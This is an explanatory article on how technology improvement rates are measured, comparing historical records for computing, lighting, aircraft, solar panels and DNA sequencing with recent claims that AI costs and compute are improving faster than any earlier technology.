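# How fast AI improves compared with earlier technologies

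## How the improvement rate of a technology is measured

A technology's improvement rate is how much some measure of its performance grows in a year. Engineers and economists have estimated such rates for computers, lamps, aircraft engines, batteries, solar panels and many other technologies, mostly to forecast prices and plan research. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now track the speed of chips, the computation used to train a model, the price of using one and the difficulty of the tasks it completes. Several of these measures multiply within a year, and people often conclude that AI is improving faster than any earlier technology. Others reply that some earlier technologies improved at comparable rates, that the growth in AI mostly reflects increased spending, or that the figures measure different things and should not be compared.

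### Exponential improvement

Measuring how fast a technology improves requires a figure of merit, a quantity that represents the technology's performance, such as lumen-hours of light per dollar or components on a chip. No single number represents performance fully. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) point out in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that a computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a cost. They used the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, but acknowledged that a transistor inside a modern chip differs from the separate transistor of earlier decades. The measured rate can depend on which figure of merit is chosen. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, give the example of processor clock frequency, which stopped rising while other measures of progress in the same chips kept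 growing.

Over decades, most figures of merit grow by a roughly constant proportion each year. The usual way to write this, which Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, also adopt, is

Q(t) = Q0·exp(kt)

Here Q0 is the performance in the starting year, t is the number of years since then, and k is the continuous rate. Taking logarithms gives ln Q(t) = ln Q0 + kt, so the record forms a straight line with slope k on a logarithmic axis. Exponential improvement can be fast or slow, depending on k. Nagy and colleagues found the same shape in beer production and offshore gas pipelines, but with a much smaller k.

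Performance grows by a factor of e^k each year, and the other ways of stating the rate follow from this. If m is the yearly multiple, then k = ln m, and the yearly growth in percent is 100·(m − 1). The doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by k, because ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) gained per year is k divided by 2.30, because ln 10 ≈ 2.30. If performance is measured by how much a dollar buys, a multiple of m means the price of a fixed quantity falls by the fraction 1 − 1/m each year.

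| Yearly multiple | Yearly growth | k | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Equivalent yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41x (doubling every two years) | 41% | 0.35 | 24 months | 0.15 | 29% |
| 1.49x | 49% | 0.40 | 21 months | 0.17 | 33% |
| 2x | 100% | 0.69 | 12 months | 0.30 | 50% |
| 5x | 400% | 1.61 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 80% |
| 10x | 900% | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 90% |

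Small differences in the annual improvement rate compound. Over ten years, a technology that improves 1.41x a year improves 32-fold, one that improves 1.49x a year improves 54-fold, and one that improves 5x a year improves almost ten-million-fold.

Researchers express improvement rates as percentages in two ways. For the doubling of chip density every two years, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give "about 40%" a year, while Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, give "around 35% per year". Both are correct, because the 40% is growth from one year to the next and the 35% is k written as a percentage. The two barely differ for slow technologies (a k of 0.03 is yearly growth of 3.05%), but the difference grows as rates rise. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*,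 define their rate as the slope of ln Q against time and give a range of 3 to 65% a year across technologies. At the top of that range, performance grows by 92% a year.

At the rates people quote for AI, confusing ordinary growth with k can reverse a ranking. "200% a year" means 3x a year if it is ordinary growth and 7.4x if it is k. Singh and colleagues estimated from patent citations that their fastest technology, a branch of network management software, improves at 228.8% a year. Their rate is k, the exponent in the equation above, so it means 9.9x a year. Read as ordinary growth, it would mean 3.3x. An AI measure that grows 5x a year, or 400%, would therefore look faster than the software, although it grows only about half as fast.

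Real records also wobble around the line. Farmer and Lafond treat each year's change as a constant drift plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. In the simplest version of their model, someone who estimates the drift from m years of change and forecasts τ years ahead should expect a squared error (in logarithms) of

σ²·(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The term τ comes from shocks still to come, and τ²/m comes from having misjudged the drift. With five years of data and a five-year forecast, the two are equal. With forty years of data, the misjudged drift accounts for only about a ninth of the total. A k that rests on a handful of years therefore deserves much less trust than one that rests on half a century, however straight the line looks.

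### Moore's law

The best-known improvement rate began as a magazine forecast. In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, what the next ten years would bring. Moore (1965), *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, based its forecast on cost. Putting more components (transistors, resistors and so on) on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but beyond some point so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. At any date, therefore, a certain number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put this number at 50 in 1965, observed that it had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year", and projected 65,000 for 1975.

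Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then at Intel, checked the forecast. This time Moore plotted the component counts of the most complex chips at each date, from the single transistor of 1959 to a memory chip of 1975. Sixteen yearly doublings had multiplied the count by about 65,000, and Moore split that increase into its causes. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface.

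The rate k is also convenient because continuous rates can be added, while factors have to be multiplied. In this example, the three causes have rates of 0.19, 0.22 and 0.29 when averaged over sixteen years, which add up, within rounding, to the 0.69 of a yearly doubling. Moore expected the cleverness to run out because the newest memory designs had almost no wasted space left. Without its 0.29, the rate drops to 0.40, a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore rounded the lost share up to half and forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that the slope changed at once instead, because the memory chips expected to keep up the old pace for a few more years lost data when radiation struck them.

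Moore's law originally described the number of components on a chip, not the chip's speed, cost or usefulness, although all of these improved too. Moore noted in 2006 that people had attached the name to "nearly any exponential change in technology", and Farmer and Lafond use it for any cost that falls exponentially over time. Comparisons with AI sometimes use Moore's law to mean a specific rate, 1.41x a year, and sometimes to mean any exponential change.

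### Wright's law and the learning rate

In the general form of Moore's law the only variable is the date. An older rule puts production in its place. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer, studied the cost of making airplanes and found that it fell by a constant proportion each time the total number built doubled. As an equation, Wright's law is

cost = a·(cumulative output)^(−b)

where cumulative output counts every unit made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Suppose that cumulative output doubles from x to 2x. The new cost is a·(2x)^(−b), which equals 2^(−b) times the old one. The starting point x has dropped out, so every doubling has the same effect, and the proportional fall per doubling is

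learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

In *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, Magee (2008) fitted the law to the price of transistors and obtained b = 0.62. Since 2^(−0.62) is 0.65, the learning rate is 35%, meaning that the price fell by 35% each time the total number of transistors ever made doubled. For solar panels, Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives a learning rate of about 20%.

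A learning rate measures improvement per doubling of cumulative production, not per year. A technology with a high learning rate can therefore improve more slowly than one with a modest learning rate if few people buy it and its production grows slowly. Comparing a learning rate with a yearly rate of improvement requires knowing how fast production grows.

### When the two laws coincide

Devendra Sahal, a scholar of technological change, worked out the connection in 1979. Let cumulative output grow exponentially at a continuous rate g, so that it equals x0·exp(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

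cost = a·x0^(−b)·exp(−bgt)

This is an exponential fall over time, in other words Moore's law in the general sense, with k = b·g.

For the transistor, b = 0.62. If cumulative output doubles every year, g is 0.69 and k is 0.43, so the price falls by 35% a year and a dollar buys 1.54 times as many transistors as the year before. This growth rate is realistic, since Moore recalled a period in the 1970s when the industry each year more than doubled the total number of transistors ever made. If cumulative output doubles only every two years, the learning rate is still 35%, but k halves to 0.21 and the price falls by 19% a year. If cumulative output grows by just 10% a year, the price falls by less than 6% a year.

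When output grows steadily, price records cannot distinguish a law based on time from Wright's law. Their predictions differ only when the growth of output changes. If production slows, the time-based law predicts that improvement will continue at the same rate, while Wright's law predicts that it will slow too.

Nagy and colleagues tested Sahal's formula on 62 technologies and found that cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every one. The values of b they measured directly were close to those they calculated from k and g. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) explain in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* why the two laws perform so similarly. If output grows at a constant rate, the two methods have exactly the same expected error. Wright's law can do better only where output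 growth fluctuates a good deal, which it usually did not in their data on 51 products and technologies.

Researchers still dispute which law is closer to the cause. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) favour the law based on time. Performance fitted an exponential in time well in all 28 technologies they examined. Fewer than half showed an equally good fit between performance and the number of patents, their measure of effort. Performance grew exponentially even where patents did not. But patents track invention more closely than they track factory experience, so this is weaker evidence against learning in production than it may seem.

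The Second World War offers a more direct test, because the war, rather than falling prices, determined how many weapons governments ordered. Our World in Data reports that costs fell faster as wartime production surged and more slowly once demand shrank, and concludes that experience drove prices down. Singh and colleagues, citing the same research, report instead that experience and a time trend independent of it contributed about equally. A yearly rate of improvement alone doesn't separate these two contributions, which complicates comparisons between an industry in a boom and one that grew slowly.

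### What kind of quantity is growing

Equal values of k can describe very different achievements, depending on whether the measure is intensive or extensive. An intensive measure is performance per unit of input, such as computation per dollar or energy per kilogram. Magee recommends this type and gives watts per kilogram and bits per second per dollar as examples. An extensive measure is a total, such as the number of transistors shipped in a year, the installed capacity of solar panels or the computation in the largest AI training run. It can grow because people build or buy more, even if the technology doesn't improve.

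A total that money buys equals spending multiplied by the amount each dollar buys, which is the intensive measure. The total's continuous growth rate is therefore exactly the sum of the growth rates of those two factors. If the total grows 5x a year and each dollar buys 1.41x as much as the year before, spending must be growing 3.5x a year. In continuous rates, the total grows at 1.61, of which 1.26 comes from spending and 0.35 from technology. Comparing the 1.61 with the rate at which batteries came to store more energy per kilogram would count growth in spending as improvement in the technology.

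Even Moore's law is not purely intensive, because part of the growth in components per chip came from making the chip bigger. Dividing the 65,000-fold increase in components per chip to 1975 by the 20-fold increase in chip area gives an increase of about 3,250-fold in components per unit of area. This is a doubling every 1.4 years, compared with every year for components per chip.

Series of records also behave differently from series of averages. Singh and colleagues define long-term improvement using only products that no earlier product matches. Moore's 1975 plot of the most complex chips is close to that. The price series in Moore's 2006 retrospective is an average. Moore divided the industry's revenue by the number of transistors it shipped, combining cheap memory with costly processors. A record series can never decline, but it can jump because of one expensive product that hardly anyone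 uses. An average changes with whatever people make and buy, so newcomers can lower it even while the field advances. Berleant and colleagues found this in their data on how long spacecraft last, where the first commercial mission to the Moon, in 2014, lasted about eleven days and looks like a step backwards on their graph.

If the typical product trails the record by a constant number of years, both series have the same growth rate, k. If the gap widens, the record grows faster, so comparing one technology's records with another's averages will favour the technology measured by its records.

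The claim that AI is improving faster than earlier technologies therefore raises two questions. The first is whether AI's rates are exceptional when all the rates are written in the same notation. The second is whether AI's rates measure the same kind of quantity as the rates for lamps, engines and chips, or whether the claim compares totals with ratios and records with averages.

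## Historical records: computing, lighting, aircraft, solar panels and DNA sequencing

Computing, lighting, aircraft, solar panels and DNA sequencing have records good enough to show how fast technologies improved before AI. People cite these five because they are success stories, so they set a higher standard for AI than an average technology would. Where the record is a price, the yearly multiple is how many times as much the same money buys after one year.

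### Computing

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, compiled the longest record of a fast technology. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) follows the cost of calculation from pencil and paper in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006, using data on 253 devices. He measured computing power in units of one person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty.

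No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern processor, so Nordhaus chained several together. He measured the earliest machines by the time they needed for an addition, those built between the Second World War and about 1975 by a formula combining calculating speed with memory and other attributes, and later ones by a suite of benchmark programs. Errors could accumulate in such a chain over a trillion-fold improvement, so a colleague checked it by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. In this direct test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion on the chained index.

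A million standard calculations cost about $500 by hand in 1850 and about $6 × 10⁻¹¹ in 2006, both in 2006 prices. This seven-trillion-fold fall averages 1.21x a year, which Nordhaus expresses as a continuous growth rate, k, of 0.19.

Hardly any of the improvement came before 1945. Until the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and the cost of calculation fell by about 1% a year. Costs fell this slowly even though manufacturers had plenty of production experience. They had built about 8,200 calculators by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920, yet the median cost of a calculation between 1900 and 1939 was only 37% below its late nineteenth-century level. A person still had to enter every number. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine did nine minutes' work in a minute and a half, a sixfold gain. As late as 1946, at a contest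 in Tokyo, a champion with an abacus finished the addition problems in 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120.

Relays and vacuum tubes removed an earlier limit on computing. A statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, though it can't distinguish that year from the years around it. Computing then improved 1.57x a year from 1945 to 1955, 1.53x from 1955 to 1965 and 1.44x from 1965 to 1975. It slowed to 1.24x a year from 1975 to 1985, and Nordhaus could not find the cause. The fastest decade was 1985 to 1995, at 2.1x a year, followed by 1.84x from 1995 to 2006. The average since 1945 is about 1.6x a year. Nordhaus gives no five-year rates, but at least one half of the fastest decade must have matched or exceeded that decade's average, so the best five years averaged 2.1x a year or more.

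Estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three. Over 156 years, an error of that size changes the growth rate k by only 0.007. Estimates of k over short periods are much more sensitive to differences in measurement. When Nordhaus compared two benchmark suites on the same 30 computers over eleven months, one gave a k of 0.24 and the other 0.38.

Official statistics showed much slower progress. From 1969 to 2004 the US government's price index for computers fell at a k of roughly 0.2, while Nordhaus found 0.51 for almost the same years. Part of the gap arises because the government adjusted for features such as clock speed and memory instead of measuring how fast a machine completed a task. The rest arises because the price of a computer also covers the drives, ports, case and software, whose prices probably fell more slowly than the processor's. In late 2005 a Dell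 desktop cost $809, of which the processor accounted for $218.

Supercomputers gained speed faster than ordinary computers, largely because they got bigger. The speed of the world's fastest supercomputer rose from 59.7 billion operations per second in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006, or 1.88x a year. The 2006 machine contained 131,072 processors, so its speed is an extensive measure, meaning one that increases with the size of the machine.

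### Lighting

Nordhaus did the same for artificial light a decade before the computing study, in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). He measured light in lumen-hours. One lumen-hour is the light that a one-lumen source gives off in an hour, and a candle gives about 13 lumens. No measurements existed for ancient light sources, so he made his own by burning wood and lighting oil lamps beside a light meter, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*.

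There are no money prices for the Stone Age, so the study also gives the labour price, which is how long an ordinary worker had to work to obtain 1,000 lumen-hours. Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* reports the figures. The labour price was 58 hours in the Paleolithic, spent gathering wood for a fire, and still about 40 hours in Babylonia with sesame-oil lamps. It was 5.4 hours in 1800, 0.22 hours (13 minutes) in 1900 and 0.00012 hours (less than half a second) in 1992.

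The labour price of light improved by about 0.06% a year from Babylonian times to 1800. From 1800 to 1992 it fell 45,000-fold, an improvement of 5.7% a year. The pace also rose within that period, from 3.3% a year in the nineteenth century to 8.5% in the twentieth.

Better lamps explain only part of the fall. Nordhaus, quoted by the American economic research institute AIER, puts the gain in efficiency between 1800 and 1992 at a factor of 900. In continuous rates, that accounts for 0.035 of the total k of 0.056. The other 0.020, a factor of 50, arises mainly because wages rose much faster than the price of fuel. For any technology, labour prices fall faster than inflation-adjusted prices when real wages rise. The difference is more than a third of the total for lighting but small for computing, where Nordhaus found a k of 0.206 measured against wages and 0.191 measured against prices in general.

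Lighting improved mostly when people changed to a different kind of lamp. According to Human Progress, a whale-oil lamp gave 0.13 lumens per watt, an early gas lamp 0.25, and an 1883 electric filament bulb 2.6. Filament bulbs improved by 1.6% a year over the next 107 years, reaching 14.2 lumens per watt. The compact fluorescent lamp from 1992, the last entry in Nordhaus's series, gave 68.3.

That last step is a 4.8-fold gain between the 1990 and 1992 entries. Spread over five years, it is 1.37x a year, the fastest five-year gain in the modern part of the series. But most households still used filament bulbs in 1992. If the series ended with those bulbs, its average gain since 1800 would be about 4.9% a year instead of 5.7%.

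Nordhaus wrote the study to show what price statistics leave out. An official price index tracks the things people buy, such as candles, kerosene and electricity. When a new product replaces an old one, statisticians commonly join the two price series at the changeover, so the index records no change at that moment even if, say, a new lamp gives ten times as much light for the same money. According to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017), the price of light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992 by the conventional method, while the price of a lumen-hour fell more than a hundredfold. The two measures diverged by a factor of at least 300, or about 3% a year for 192 years. Any comparison that takes one technology's rate from an official index and another's from a direct measure of performance has the same kind of error.

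British data show a similar but slower improvement. In *Seven centuries of energy services*, Fouquet and Pearson (2006) reconstructed the price of light in the United Kingdom from 1300, adjusting for inflation and weighting each kind of lamp by how much people used it. The real price of light in 2000 was less than one three-thousandth of its level in 1800, so the amount of light a given sum could buy grew by 4.1% a year. Total consumption rose 25,000-fold over the same two centuries, or 5.2% a year.

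Over the whole seven centuries, the average improvement was much lower, at about 1.4% a year. This rate is based on Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, which uses an extended version of the series and gives prices of about £34,000 per million lumen-hours in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both at 2000 prices. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* attributes the fall up to 2000 to energy becoming 10 times cheaper and lamps becoming nearly 1,400 times more efficient.

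### Aircraft

The usual measure of aircraft performance is the speed record. On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers' Flyer flew at only about 11 km/h over the ground because it was heading into a strong wind. Orville Wright estimated its airspeed at a little over 45 feet per second, or 49 km/h. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, which certifies aviation records, accepted its first speed record in 1906, when Alberto Santos-Dumont reached 41 km/h in Paris.

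By September 1913 the air speed record was 204 km/h. Aircraft with piston engines raised it to 755 km/h in April 1939, and a British jet, the Gloster Meteor, raised it to 976 km/h in November 1945. The Lockheed YF-12A reached 3,332 km/h in May 1965. Its close relative, the SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft, flew at 3,530 km/h on 28 July 1976, and that record still stands.

The aircraft speed record rose 71-fold from 1903 to 1976, an average of 6.1% a year. Growth averaged 16% a year until 1913 and 5% from then until 1939. Jets and supersonic designs raised it to 6.5% between 1945 and 1965. Growth fell to 0.5% a year over the next eleven years, and the record has not risen since 1976. The average from 1903 to 2026 is therefore 3.5% a year.

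The official airspeed record grew fastest in the five years from September 1908 to September 1913, when it rose from 52.7 km/h to 204 km/h, or 1.31x a year. This slightly overstates the progress because the official list omitted faster flights by the Wrights. Wilbur Wright had averaged 59 km/h over 24 miles in 1905, and using that speed as the starting point lowers the rate for the same five years to 1.28x a year.

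The speed record also depends on which aircraft qualify. In 1967 the X-15, an American rocket plane, flew at 7,274 km/h, twice the speed of the SR-71. It doesn't hold the record because a bomber carried it aloft and released it in flight. Including it would raise average growth in speed between 1903 and 1967 to about 8% a year. A single aircraft could also raise the record sharply. In March 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 raised it from 1,323 to 1,822 km/h, a gain of 38% in one day.

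### Solar panels

The price of solar modules per watt of capacity has had one of the steadiest declines of any energy technology. Our World in Data combines prices collected by Lafond and colleagues with later ones from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). In 2019 dollars, a watt cost $1,865 in 1956, shortly before satellites became the first serious use. It cost $106 in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019. On average, the price fell by a factor of 1.15 a year over the first twenty years and by a factor of 1.14, or 12%, a year over the next forty-three.

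Sahal's formula converts solar's learning rate of about 20% (b = 0.32) into a yearly rate. Between 1976 and 2019, the world's cumulative solar capacity grew from 0.3 to roughly 580,000 megawatts, or about 40% a year, so g is 0.34. Multiplying b by g gives k = 0.11, or a price fall of about 10% a year. The actual fall was slightly faster because the 20% comes from a line fitted to the prices in all the years, and the first and last prices don't lie exactly on it.

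Solar's learning rate is ordinary, and much lower than the transistor's 35%. Solar prices fell quickly because output grew by 40% a year for decades, with much help from government subsidies in Japan, Germany, China and elsewhere.

Solar module prices stopped falling in the mid-2000s because demand for purified silicon exceeded supply. Then new silicon plants opened, Chinese manufacturers expanded, and module prices fell by about 75% from the end of 2009 to the end of 2014, according to IRENA. This is a fourfold improvement in five years, or 1.32x a year. Some of the fall was a return to the earlier trend after the shortage, so this rate overstates how fast the technology itself was improving.

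### DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing means reading the order of the chemical bases in DNA. Its cost fell faster than that of any other technology in this comparison. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked sequencing costs at the laboratories it funds. Its figures include labour, chemicals, overheads and machines, with the price of each machine spread over three years. They exclude the development of new methods and most of the analysis that follows sequencing.

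Sequencing a human-sized genome cost $95.3 million in September 2001 and $525 in May 2022, the last figure in DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. The cost fell about 180,000-fold in 20.7 years, or 1.80x a year. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, according to Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, so the real cost fell a few percent a year faster.

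Until October 2007 the laboratories used a method Frederick Sanger invented in the 1970s, with machines that read stretches of 500 to 600 bases in thin glass tubes. Sequencing costs fell 13-fold in six years, or 1.53x a year, somewhat faster than Moore's law. From January 2008 the figures come from newer machines, which read very large numbers of short fragments at the same time, most of them 75 to 150 bases long.

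*The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, lists the cost of sequencing a genome for each quarter. It was $7.15 million in October 2007, $342,502 a year later and $70,333 in October 2009. That is a 102-fold fall in two years, or 10x a year. In the fastest five-year period, from April 2007 to April 2012, the cost fell from $9.05 million to $5,901, or 4.3x a year.

This is a drop in cost per unit, and higher spending does not account for it. The institute's budget for its sequencing centres fell from about $124 million in 2007 to $111 million in 2009. Over the two years from October 2007, the total amount of DNA that the centres had sequenced since 2001 grew 52-fold.

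The amount of sequencing assumed per genome rose during the burst. Laboratories read every part of a genome several times to catch errors and fit the pieces together, and the short fragments from the new machines required more readings. The institute therefore assumed 6 readings of each base for the old machines and 30 for most of the new ones. The cost of raw sequence, which doesn't include this allowance, fell even faster, from $397 to $0.78 per million bases in the same two years, or 23x a year.

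However, the later product was less complete. Short fragments are hard to assemble from scratch, so the laboratories matched them against the human genome that earlier projects had pieced together. Wetterstrand and LoTempio remark that the thousand-dollar genome is really a thousand-dollar alignment. Few of the human genomes priced in the series were actually sequenced, either. For most of the period, the institute calculated what a human genome would have cost from the cost of sequencing all sorts of DNA, including that of chickens and sea urchins. These differences come nowhere near explaining a hundredfold fall, but they make 10x a year a rough figure.

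Progress slowed sharply after 2012. Sequencing a genome cost $5,901 in April 2012 and still cost $4,211 three years later, an improvement of only 1.12x a year. Then the HiSeq X Ten, a system that ran many machines of the same type side by side, cut the cost to $1,363 within three months. It took almost seven more years to reach $525, an improvement of 1.15x a year. Over the whole decade, the average improvement was 1.27x a year, slower than Moore's law.

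Wright's law describes these changes of pace surprisingly well. The figures below compare each fall in the cost per genome with the growth in the centres' cumulative output.

| Period | Yearly improvement in cost per genome | Yearly growth in cumulative output | Fall in cost per doubling of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | 1.53x | 1.8x | 40% |
| October 2007 to October 2009 | 10x | 7.2x | 56% |
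| October 2009 to April 2012 | 2.7x | 3.4x | 43% |
| April 2012 to May 2022 | 1.27x | 1.4x | 39% |

Apart from the two years when the new machines arrived, the cost fell by about 40% with each doubling, and the yearly rate changed mainly because output grew at different speeds. The centres' budget fell from $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020, so they sequenced more because sequencing had become cheaper. The pattern therefore doesn't show that experience caused the fall in cost. The count also excludes other laboratories' output and everything from before 2001.

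The institute's series ends in 2022. In 2024 the largest manufacturer, Illumina, said its machines could sequence a genome for $200, according to the trade publication Front Line Genomics. This figure may not include the labour and overheads that the institute counts, so comparing the two doesn't reliably show how fast the cost changed between 2022 and 2024.

### The five records compared

The average rate of improvement depends heavily on how many years it covers. DNA sequencing improved by an average of 1.80x a year, but its record covers only 21 years, including those when it improved fastest. Computing's average of 1.21x a year includes almost a century of mechanical calculators. Over the 21 years from 1985 to 2006, computing improved by an average of 1.96x a year, faster than sequencing's average over its whole record.

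Sequencing's lead comes from its best five years, which were about twice as fast as computing's best decade. None of the other four technologies has a documented period when unit cost fell tenfold a year. Lighting, solar panels and aircraft all reached between 1.3x and 1.4x in their best five years, and the uncertainties in those figures are larger than the differences between them. Aircraft and lighting also improved at nearly the same average rate, but lighting would be clearly last, at 4.1% a year, if measured by its inflation-adjusted British price instead of by hours of work.

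| Rank by average | Technology and figure of merit | Start and end of record | Average yearly multiple | Best five years | Rank by best five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DNA sequencing: cost per genome | $95.3 million (2001) to $525 (2022) | 1.80x | 4.3x (2007–2012) | 1 |
| 2 | Computing: cost per million calculations, 2006 dollars | About $500 (1850) to $0.00000000006 (2006) | 1.21x; about 1.6x since 1945 | At least 2.1x (within 1985–1995) | 2 |
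| 3 | Solar modules: price per watt, 2019 dollars | $106 (1976) to $0.38 (2019) | 1.14x | About 1.3x (2009–2014) | 3 to 5, too close to separate |
| 4 | Aircraft: speed record | 49 km/h (1903) to 3,530 km/h (1976) | 1.061x | About 1.3x (1908–1913) | 3 to 5, too close to separate |
| 5 | Lighting: hours of work per 1,000 lumen-hours | 5.4 (1800) to 0.00012 (1992) | 1.057x | About 1.4x (to 1992, from one change of lamp) | 3 to 5, too close to separate |

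## The claim that AI is improving faster than any earlier technology

DNA sequencing improved fastest of the five historical technologies, at 4.3x a year in its best five years. People who call AI's progress unprecedented usually quote higher figures for AI.

### Altman's tenfold claim

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known version of the claim in his essay *Three Observations* on 9 February 2025. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He said Moore's law changed the world with a doubling every 18 months, and called the fall in AI's cost "unbelievably stronger".

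A doubling every 18 months is 1.59x a year, or a k of 0.46. A tenfold yearly fall has a k of 2.30, five times as large, so AI would gain in one year what computing gained in five. Altman's version of Moore's law is faster than the two-year doubling Moore forecast in 1975, but it matches the roughly 1.6x a year that Nordhaus found for the cost of computing since 1945. Altman's tenfold figure for AI is less precise. His example is the price per token (a short piece of text, the unit companies bill by), which he says fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Even if that drop took a full 18 months, it works out to 28x a year, nearly three times the tenfold rate.

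The tenfold fall applies to a level of AI that already exists. But in the same essay, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step up in intelligence therefore multiplies the resources needed, and Altman saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025 Altman was talking of "intelligence too cheap to meter". In November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said it was a reasonable estimate that the cost of a given level of intelligence had recently been falling 40x a year. *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide by the European think tank CFG, repeats an OpenAI employee's figure of a 99% fall in 18 months, or about 22x a year, and says the cost of solar power took almost 40 years to fall as far. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a similar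 claim about AI chips.

### Epoch's comparison with phones, solar panels and genomes

In August 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, studied whether training runs could keep growing until 2030. It compared technologies by scale instead of price, setting the growth of training compute, about 4x a year, beside the peak growth of three earlier technologies.

| What grew | Years | Yearly multiple | k | Doubling time |
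|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading AI models | Trend as of 2024 | 4x | 1.39 | 6 months |
| Human genomes sequenced | 2008–2015 | 3.3x | 1.19 | 7 months |
| Mobile phone adoption | 1980–1987 | 2x | 0.69 | 12 months |
| Installed solar capacity | 2001–2010 | 1.5x | 0.41 | 21 months |

Epoch compared AI's current trend with the best years of earlier technologies, which favors the earlier technologies. It also expected AI's growth to last, judging that a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. That increase would be as large as the one from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023.

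### Statements from 2026

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, also from Epoch, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls by a factor of 13 each year. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years. By their count, AI's price is falling four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of compute, 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries, and 54 times as fast as that of electricity in the century to 1973.

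These multiples make sense as ratios of continuous rates. A 13x yearly fall is a k of 2.56, and a quarter of that is 0.64, or 1.9x a year, which is close to sequencing's long-run average. So the comparison is between a few years of AI and the whole sequencing record, including its slow years. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), the full report behind that summary, makes the stronger claim that none of the other prices ever fell so fast. For sequencing, whether that is true depends on which cost is measured. In the two years after October 2007, the cost per genome fell 10x a year, but the cost of raw sequence fell 23x a year.

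In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored forecasts of AI progress against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it.

In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. The widest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem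 of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the flow of fluids.

A few forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI automating its own research within two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

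Todd's scoring counters the claim that AI is overhyped, but it measures forecast error, not the rate of improvement. Forecasts of genome sequencing costs would have been at least as far off. Costs had fallen 1.53x a year over the six years to October 2007. Someone who extended that trend would have expected a genome to cost about $3 million two years later, but it cost $70,333. Todd also attributes part of the error in the AI forecasts to ordinary caution. In early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent speed-up would continue, so Todd often forecast values halfway between the old trend and the new one.

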